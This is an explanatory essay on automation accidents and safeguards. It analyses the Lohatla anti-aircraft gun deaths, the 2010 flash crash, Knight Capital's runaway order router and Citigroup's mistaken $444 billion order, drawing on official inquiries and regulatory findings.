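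A month after Kahn and colleagues published, the crew of USS Gettysburg made an error much like the Army's in 2003. Both crews fired at friendly aircraft returning to base. Both had poor links to other units and took the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile, without knowing that IFF was faulty. The larger team on the cruiser did not correct the mistake in time. This suggests that Navy practice did not protect the crew from trusting its equipment too much, since the sailors did not doubt a display that showed jets near their own carrier as unknown.

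The comparison between the services therefore explains the Vincennes and Patriot accidents better than it explains Gettysburg's. The Defense Science Board's diagnosis fits both the Patriot accidents and Gettysburg's. The Board listed unreliable IFF and poor information sharing as shortfalls ahead of Patriot's automatic operation, and said that these two problems went beyond Patriot. More sceptical crews might have waited longer before firing, which would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would still have lacked the information to recognise it.

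In the 2006 test, the Army borrowed from the Navy by giving a Patriot battalion a new centre for firing decisions, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. The friendly-fire errors continued. Hawley cautions that the crews were too poorly trained for a fair test, so it could not show whether the Navy's model would have worked for soldiers who knew how to use it.

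## The anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers at Lohatla in 2007

On 12 October 2007, during a training exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape province, an army anti-aircraft gun swung to the left and fired along a row of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The army's board of inquiry blamed a broken mechanical link, though writers on autonomous weapons often cite the accident as a case of a robot that attacked its own side. Nobody has shown that a computer misidentified a target, as the Patriot computers did in 2003. The South African government does not appear to have published the board's full report, so outsiders can judge its finding only from ministers' statements and press reports.

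### The gun and the exercise

The Oerlikon 35 mm is a Swiss anti-aircraft gun on a towed carriage. It can turn through a full circle, and each of its two barrels fires about 550 shells a minute. According to The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies*, the gun can automatically target aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, fire when they come into range, and reload without human help. The army reportedly acquired 169 of these guns in 1963. In 1990 it had 48 upgraded to the Mark V version, with new Italian radars to direct them, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*.

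The crews at Lohatla were using very little of this automation. The fullest official account is the defence minister's statement to Parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight Mark V guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. These crews were using live ammunition for the first time. Another battery had completed the same exercise shortly before, firing 500 to 800 shells from each of the eight guns without trouble.

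Lekota told Parliament that the gun has two modes. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within safety limits that a computer enforces. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrels in place. All eight guns were set to manual.

Firing began at 7 a.m. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst. Many people were in its path because a gun at the end of a row points at all the others when it turns 90 degrees toward them. The seven crews to its left had 28 members in total.

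### Eight shells, twenty or five hundred

The first press reports described a much longer and more chaotic event. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that an officer had gone to help clear a jam when a shell went off by accident and exploded ammunition in the magazines. It said the gun then spun through 360 degrees until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, and that the officer could not shut it down because a "computer gremlin" had taken over.

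Later accounts gave much smaller numbers but disagree with one another. In his written statement, Lekota said the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as telling Parliament that the same burst took an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), a report on the board's findings, gives eight shells in two seconds. These figures can be checked against the gun's rate of fire, about nine shells a second from each barrel.

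| Account | Shells | Duration given | Time needed at the gun's rate of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues | 500 | None | 27 seconds, with both barrels firing |
| Mail & Guardian | 15 to 20 | One-eighth of a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Lekota, written statement | 15 to 20 | Under a second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

One barrel would fire only a single shell in an eighth of a second, so the most widely repeated figure is impossible. Lekota's fifteen to twenty shells would take about two seconds, which fits Engelbrecht's duration, and Engelbrecht's eight shells would take just under one second, which fits Lekota's "under a second". Someone may have mixed up the two sets of figures, though nothing published confirms this.

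All the later versions describe a very short burst, which casts doubt on the story of the officer who fought to shut the gun down. She may well have been helping with the stoppage, but two seconds left no time for a long struggle. It also gave the exercise's safety officer no real chance to intervene. In Scharre's terms, the gun was very hazardous and no person could correct it in time, so safety depended entirely on physical barriers in place before anyone fired.

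### A broken link in gun 124

The army appointed a retired major general, Johan Jooste, to lead the board of inquiry. The Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007) reported Lekota as saying that Jooste was not "beholden" to anybody and would not hesitate to point out mistakes. The board had to establish the cause, decide whether anyone was criminally or civilly liable, and recommend how to prevent another accident. Independent engineers and scientists led its technical committee.

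Lekota announced the main findings on 25 January 2008. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), gun number 124 failed when the link broke between the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. The board checked all 48 Mark V guns and found sheared pins in ten of them.

Press reports of the announcement do not explain how a broken link made the gun swing. The lever's name suggests that it switches the gun between turning by hand and turning by motor. If so, a sheared pin could leave the motor engaged with the gearbox while the lever still pointed to manual. This inference rests only on the part's name, but it would explain how the gun could swing suddenly and powerfully when, according to Lekota, the guns were on manual.

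The board also learned that a pin had failed on a 35 mm gun in another country. Lekota said that the manufacturer had not reported this failure to South Africa or explained how to correct such a failure or maintain the pin. If that is right, Lohatla was the second failure, and the first should have led to inspections of every gun of the type. Operators often depend on the manufacturer to tell them about defects found abroad. The US Army was better informed before the Dhahran attack because it had Israeli data on Patriot's timing error.

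This part of the finding comes from only one side. Lekota would not name the manufacturer and did not know whether it accepted responsibility. After losing nine soldiers, the army also had an interest in finding a foreign supplier at fault.

The army had already stopped firing all its 35 mm guns while it looked for the cause, according to a ministerial reply published by the People's Assembly, a website that tracks South Africa's Parliament. The board recommended four further steps:

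- Technicians should inspect and service the guns before anyone trained with them again.
- Training should take place without live ammunition.
- The guns should be redesigned so that crews could handle them more safely.
- The army should test the guns in operation before accepting them for service a second time.

The last recommendation implicitly criticizes the army as a buyer, because the army had accepted these guns in 1991. Either the original tests missed a weak part, or the part wore out and later inspections missed it. The soldiers' union, SANDU, suspected the second. The Sowetan newspaper reported that the union had raised concerns about the weapons' age and maintenance and wanted the army to withdraw all similar ones until independent ballistics experts had certified them as safe.

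### The clamp, the end-stops and the upgrade

A sheared pin was probably not enough to cause the accident by itself. Ten guns had one, but Lekota reported only one gun swinging out of control. In the earlier exercise, eight guns had fired a total of at least 4,000 shells without incident. If all ten pins had already sheared by then, and the eight guns were chosen at random from the 48, there was an 87 percent chance that at least one of them had a sheared pin. The obvious difference on 12 October was that technicians had just worked on gun 124. Lekota did not say in his statements whether they had moved the lever or loosened the clamp.

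Lekota said that crews clamped the barrels so that they could not move from side to side, so it is unclear how this gun turned far enough to fire along the row. Pieter Groenewald, defence spokesman for the opposition Freedom Front Plus, raised a similar question about static safety pins, which he said also restricted the gun's firing area.

Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a defence company, made the most serious objection. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun had no end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc. Young said that they would also have disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems. His objection stands even if the board was right about the pin, because end-stops are meant to limit the damage when a part breaks. They were especially necessary at Lohatla because the guns stood 20 metres apart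 and the crews were using live ammunition for the first time.

The board and the police concluded that negligence played no part, which is hard to accept if Young was right. But Young had not examined gun 124, and the public findings neither confirm nor rule out missing end-stops.

Young also blamed the way the guns had been modernised. His company had worked on two upgrade programmes for the air defence artillery in the mid-1990s. Days after the accident he told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that during firing trials "I personally saw a gun go out of control several times". The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. Young said he had heard at the time that Oerlikon had warned against putting the Mark V under fully automatic control. Oerlikon took no part in the upgrade because South Africa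 was under an arms embargo. The state arms agency released money one year at a time, so programmes were often rushed.

The missing end-stops are a more convincing explanation of Lohatla than the rushed upgrade. The pin failure abroad suggests a weakness in the gun itself rather than in South African modifications, and software that aims the gun should have had no role in manual mode. If Young's memory of the trials is accurate, people involved in the programme knew more than a decade before the accident that these guns could swing without warning, much as Army testers knew about Patriot's mistakes long before 2003. Young seems to be the only witness who has described these trials in public.

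### The police case and the missing report

A police investigation also found a mechanical fault and no negligence. By late January 2008 the police had sent their file to the provincial director of public prosecutions, and Engelbrecht expected the director to order an inquest. An inquest would have helped a good deal, because South African inquests are held in public to determine whether anyone is to blame for a death. No outcome appears to have become public, either for this case or for a separate Labour Department investigation.

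Lekota had promised Parliament that the results would be public as soon as possible. Officials briefed the families in January 2008, but his spokesman then said the full report was unlikely to be released, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Groenewald objected that without the report, Parliament could not see how the board had reached its conclusion or whether its reasoning was sound.

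Some time after Lekota left office, Groenewald asked again. The new minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, replied that the report was complete but sensitive, and that the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATHLA REPORT*, which carries Groenewald's response, adds that boards of inquiry had still not finished their work on eight other deaths since 2007. Sisulu's answer implies that she, the department's civilian head, had not read the report on one of the army's worst training accidents.

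Parliament did not press very hard either. In November 2008, the defence committee reviewed the department's year. The army section of its report, reproduced in the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *ATC081120* (2008), mentions Exercise Seboka, during which the soldiers died, only as training that recruits had completed. The same section notes that poorly serviceable equipment was a recurring problem.

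The government does not appear to have released the full report since. The armed forces handled a more recent accident the same way. After three submariners died in 2023, the navy's board announced its findings, but the report was still secret in June 2025, according to the Daily Maverick (2025).

### The robot that probably wasn't

The idea of a robot out of control spread within a week. Lemonodor's *A Taste Of The Future* (2007), a blog post collecting the conflicting reports, quotes the technology site Gizmodo's headline "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9". On 18 October, Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) stated that the gun had been operating under fully automatic control. That claim looks like a misreading of Young's remarks about the upgrade. Lekota had told Parliament two days earlier that the guns were on manual.

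A day later, Engadget partly corrected its earlier report in *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). The expert, Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's, said the accident was "not a robot gone out of control" and suspected that a jammed shell had set off the ammunition. The board settled on a different mechanical cause, but he was right to doubt the software theory.

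The earlier version was still being repeated more than fifteen years after the board reported. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) listed Lohatla among deaths caused by robots and attributed it to "a possible software failure" that made the gun fire dozens of rounds in less than a second. Both barrels together could fire only about 18 rounds in that time, and Lekota said that only one barrel fired. Lohatla is poor evidence for the article's broader argument for regulating robots, though that argument does not depend on it.

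If the official account is correct, people aimed the gun, chose the target and started firing. The only thing the gun did unexpectedly was turn. A motor that turns a gun is no more an automated decision than power steering is, so Lohatla probably was not an automation accident. More automation might have helped, because in electric mode a computer would have enforced the limits on where the barrels could point, provided those limits still worked with a sheared pin. MountainRunner's *Automation not a factor in 'Robotic rampage'?* (2007) observed that the mere presence of automation can change the debate about an accident. At Lohatla, it drew attention to software and away from the clamp and the end-stops.

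The software theory cannot be ruled out. Young saw these guns move on their own in trials, and a physical fault in one part does not prove that every other part worked. The full report could probably settle the question by showing whether gun 124's motor was running that morning and what was controlling it.

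## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

Software was certainly involved in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, unlike at Lohatla, but people still disagree about whose software was responsible. US share indices had already fallen by more than 4 percent that day. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. in New York, they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss in value at $1 trillion.

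### The traders and the E-mini

The crash began in index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The most heavily traded was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000. An investor who owns shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because the seller gains if the market falls.

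Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so markets need intermediaries. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell and earns the small difference between the two prices. High-frequency trading firms do something similar by computer, many times a second. No E-mini trader had a duty to keep buying when prices fell.

Other firms trade on price differences between markets. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares in its index, they buy the E-mini and sell the shares. This keeps prices in the two markets close together, but it also spreads a fall in one market to the other.

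### Thirteen minutes of selling

The official account is a joint report by the staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of the report's summary. Fears about Greek government debt had unsettled investors that day. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

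At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but it was widely identified as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the market. It used an algorithm set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

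High-frequency firms probably bought many of the first contracts and soon held about 3,300. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell by 3 percent. With few other buyers left, they began passing contracts among themselves. They traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders totaled less than about $58 million, under 1 percent of the morning's level.

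### How selling fed on itself

Tying sales to volume makes sense only if heavy trading means there are many buyers. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the selling itself raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

Suppose that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times within the minute as firms resell it. Then:

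Next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × this minute's sales)

| Minute | Contracts sold if *k* = 5 | Contracts sold if *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

With five trades per contract, sales level off at about 1,640 a minute. Above about 11 trades per contract (1 divided by 0.09), each contract sold leads to more than one extra sale a minute later, and the selling speeds up until the order is complete.

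According to the exchange's own figures in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), traders exchanged 73,880 E-minis between 2:30 and 2:35 and 276,094 between 2:45 and 2:50. At the earlier pace, 9 percent of volume was about 1,330 contracts a minute, so the fund's whole order would have taken 56 minutes, compared with only 15 at the later pace. Some of the extra volume came from other frightened traders, so the feedback explains only part of the increase.

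### Five seconds in Chicago, a penny in New York

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading. Many investors place stop orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. Stop Logic pauses the market if such a chain would move the price outside a range of 6 index points. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new price.

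The pause in E-mini trading lasted five seconds. CME Group wrote in a letter to the SEC that the E-mini reopened slightly above its low of 1,056 points and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling. The sudden drop had made trading firms' own systems shut off, as designed, and staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. Some suspected faulty data. Others worried that exchanges would cancel their trades, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms reduced their trading or withdrew from the market.

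Sell orders then reached "stub quotes", prices far from market value that market makers posted only because they had to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Other shares traded at $100,000.

Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. According to the SEC, the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel every trade priced at least 60 percent away from the security's 2:40 price, which undid more than 20,000 trades. An investor who had sold at 59 percent below the 2:40 price got no relief. For the market as a whole, the crash was closer to a near miss than an accident, though some investors lost money.

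### Who caused it

The fund sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts in the thirteen minutes of the fall, or 7 to 8 percent of the volume in that time. Its defenders pointed out that its order was only about 1 percent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported, but the share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of the order's effect during the fall. According to the joint report, investors who were reducing their holdings in those minutes sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who were adding to theirs bought. Without the fund's 35,000 there might have been no shortfall in buying, although some of the buyers may have come in only because prices were falling.

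However, the fund sold the other 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. A large seller was therefore not enough to make the market fall. The market also had to run out of buyers, and the main rival explanations differ on why it did.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with the accounts on both sides. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their trading in the three days before the crash. These accounts were responsible for about a third of the volume on those days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Other market makers held at most 1,500, so the two groups could not take on an order of 75,000.

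The researchers then tested whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour as prices fell, and found little sign of it. But even on ordinary days, these traders' share of the sales that used up other traders' waiting buy orders rose from about 34 percent overall to 55 percent just before the price dropped a step. They were quick to sell to the last buyers at the old price, whereas a traditional market maker would more often have been one of those buyers. *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version of the paper (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that the high-frequency firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* explains that critics call what such firms offer "phantom liquidity" because the firms can cancel their orders almost at once.

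This research supports the official account less than it seems to, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the research. The two accounts are therefore not fully independent, and neither were the two Patriot batteries' reports of the same false missile.

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* attributes the loss of buyers to a breakdown in trading between markets. Normally, a fund that sells E-mini futures in Chicago indirectly reaches everyone who wants to buy US shares, because other firms buy the futures and sell the shares. If those firms stop, the fund can sell only to whoever is in the E-mini market at that moment. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, Menkveld and Yueshen report that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

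The joint report seems to contradict this, since firms that traded between markets told investigators they were still buying E-minis as the price collapsed. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that traders of this type had absorbed most of the excess selling. But these firms may still have bought too little to keep prices aligned. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because prices drifting apart could be a result of panic as well as a cause.

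Accounts of how the algorithm sold also conflict. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were to sell immediately at whatever price was available.

In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao's software kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them with it so that nobody could fill them. Regulators said that his orders sometimes made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

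The guilty plea does not show that Sarao caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days without a crash, and the regulators said he switched the software off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have discouraged some buyers in the two hours before that. The case is stronger evidence of poor oversight at the exchange, CME, which had reviewed more than 3 million messages from the hour around the crash and reported no evidence of illegal trading.

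The regulators were probably right that the fund's order started the fall, but they were less successful at explaining why so few people would buy. According to *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010), their report had many impressive graphs and "few convincing answers".

### An automatic stop

The E-mini lost 1.7 percent in the 15 seconds before the pause. No supervisor could have noticed this, worked out the cause and stopped the market in that time. In Scharre's terms, the fund's staff were at best "on the loop". They could presumably have cancelled the order at any point, but it ran to the end.

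Five seconds is also too short for most people to reconsider anything. The pause mainly let new buy orders collect before trading resumed, and computers probably sent most of them. Human decisions mattered much more in the market for individual shares, where they first made the crash worse. Staying out was prudent for any one firm that distrusted its data, but when many firms stayed out together, some prices fell to a penny. The same people then checked their data and resumed trading, and prices recovered.

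The price reached its low at the exact second of the pause, then rose even though the fund was selling faster than before. This is good evidence that the pause helped end the fall. It is hard to be certain, because Stop Logic acts only after an extreme move, when prices may be about to rebound anyway. CME itself wrote only that Stop Logic had "arguably" worked very well.

The exchange had already installed the safeguard that worked. The rule for halting the whole stock market was not triggered, because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell by about 9 percent. A market is unusually easy to stop safely, since five seconds without trading does investors little harm.

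### Circuit breakers and price bands

On 10 June 2010, the SEC approved the first new safeguard, which required every US exchange to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Clearer rules for cancelling trades followed in September, and the SEC banned stub quotes later that year. An advisory committee of eight academics and regulators made 14 further suggestions, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

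Two permanent kinds of protection began to replace the first pauses in 2013:

- **Price bands** prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 percent either way, and wider near the open and close. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.
- **Market-wide circuit breakers** halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent the market closes for the day.

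The 7 percent threshold would have halted trading on 6 May 2010. Neither protection controls the orders a single firm's software sends to the market, which were the problem at Knight Capital in 2012.

Madhavan (2012) predicted in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* that the reforms would help but that a different trigger could still cause another flash crash. Something close to this happened on 24 August 2015. Share prices plunged at the opening after heavy losses in China, and the price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Market makers could not tell what a fund was worth while some of its shares were paused or not yet open, so they offered very low prices or none. About a fifth of the funds fell by 20 percent or more, compared with about a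 twentieth of ordinary shares. The pauses protected individual shares but made the funds harder to price. The exchanges later adopted a common procedure for reopening paused shares.

The market-wide circuit breaker had an easier test in March 2020, when the pandemic drove the S&P 500 down by 7 percent on four days: the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time and resumed without a repeat of the penny trades of 2010. On three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The lower closes are consistent with the halts working as intended, because investors had real news to react to and a circuit breaker is meant to give them time to find buyers, not to hold prices up.

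Price bands can also malfunction. On 3 June 2024, a software error in the system that publishes them triggered pauses in about 40 securities, and shares in Berkshire Hathaway briefly traded 99 percent below their real price. The exchange cancelled those trades. Perrow warned that safety devices add complexity, which is as true of price bands as it was of the Fermi reactor.

In April 2025, new US tariffs caused the sharpest stock market falls since the pandemic. The S&P 500 lost about 6 percent on 4 April, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Three days later, a false report that the tariffs would be paused sent prices sharply up and back down within minutes. The circuit breaker could not have stopped the jump, because it responds only to falls.

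## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012

The firm that sends orders is responsible for stopping bad ones before they reach the market. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, took 45 minutes to stop its own software from sending unintended orders and lost more than $460 million.

The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but its chief executive, Tom Joyce, gave a similar explanation. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, Joyce blamed a "large software bug" that had triggered "dormant" code.

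### Seven servers out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

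The failure developed in four steps:

1. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. In the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the exchange's new programme.
2. From 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
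3. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg.
4. Power Peg sent child orders, the market filled them, and it sent more. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Knight then had to undo these positions at a loss. Popper (2012), a *New York Times* reporter, put the cost at $10 million a minute.

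### The emails and the repair

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The wording may also have made the error look harmless, since Power Peg had been out of use for nine years and was supposed to be disabled.

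Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source the position was coming from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and SMARS kept trading while technicians looked for the cause.

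In one attempted repair, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the failure worse. Returning to the previous version is a common response when new software malfunctions, but here the previous version contained Power Peg. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too. Scharre considers an understanding of how a system will respond essential to controlling it. Knight's staff could intervene, but they lacked that understanding.

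### The market access rule

A regulation already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), six months after the flash crash, and all of it was in force by the end of 2011. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject two kinds of order before they reach the market:

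- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.

The rule sets no numerical limits and leaves each broker to choose "appropriate" ones. The broker reviews its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that the controls comply. Brokers therefore approve their own safeguards, much as armed services mostly approve their own weapons.

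Most of Knight's safeguards checked customers' orders before they entered SMARS, when the 212 orders were still normal. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those going in. It capped the price of some orders, but not those that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's mistaken positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, and even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, so at the same rate it would have lost about $7 million on a $100 million position.

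Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the first review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

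Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule. The SEC also sped up work on new rules for automated systems, according to Bloomberg's *Knight Losses Spur Tighter Automated Trading Rules* (2012), but those rules were for exchanges, and the fault was in a broker's software.

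### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Ten years later, an error at Citigroup severely tested automatic limits of the kind Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

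The trader then checked a field that normally displays an order's total value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A window listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the trader dismissed the rest without reading them all. A final window correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

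| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it at entry | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended it during the sale | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it | $24.6 billion |
| The market bought it | $1.4 billion |
| **Total** | **$444 billion** |

Citigroup sold only 0.3 percent of the mistaken order and lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss. The limits only partly explain why the sale was so small. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the whole day, so it had sold little when the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

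The trader noticed the mistake while looking at the desk's overall risk. Two monitoring teams had missed it. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, even though it was searching the newswires to find out why the market had fallen. The other team, whose software had filtered out most of its alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

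A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the London desk didn't get one until 11 days after the mistake. Citigroup set it at $4 billion, which would still let through a $58 million order with an extra zero. It also cut the limit for each stock in an order from $2 billion to $250 million, and tightened a control that suspends sales when a price moves too far. Staff had loosened that control from 5 to 15 percent early in the pandemic and never reviewed it.

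The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, had criticised Citigroup's controls every year from 2018 to 2021 and again in January 2022, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). In August 2020 Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how London traders overrode warnings, including in the system involved in the 2022 mistake.

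A failure at Citigroup in May 2021 was even more like Knight's. An order router generated 1,066,493 orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Four months earlier, staff had switched off a redundant check in the router, and a software bug had also disabled the check for duplicate orders.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

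### Whether a firm's own losses are enough

Firms that pay for their own mistakes have a reason to prevent them, even if no regulator inspects their software. Knight paid for nearly all of its mistake. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Cancelling all the irregular trades would have spared Knight and given every other broker less reason to be careful.

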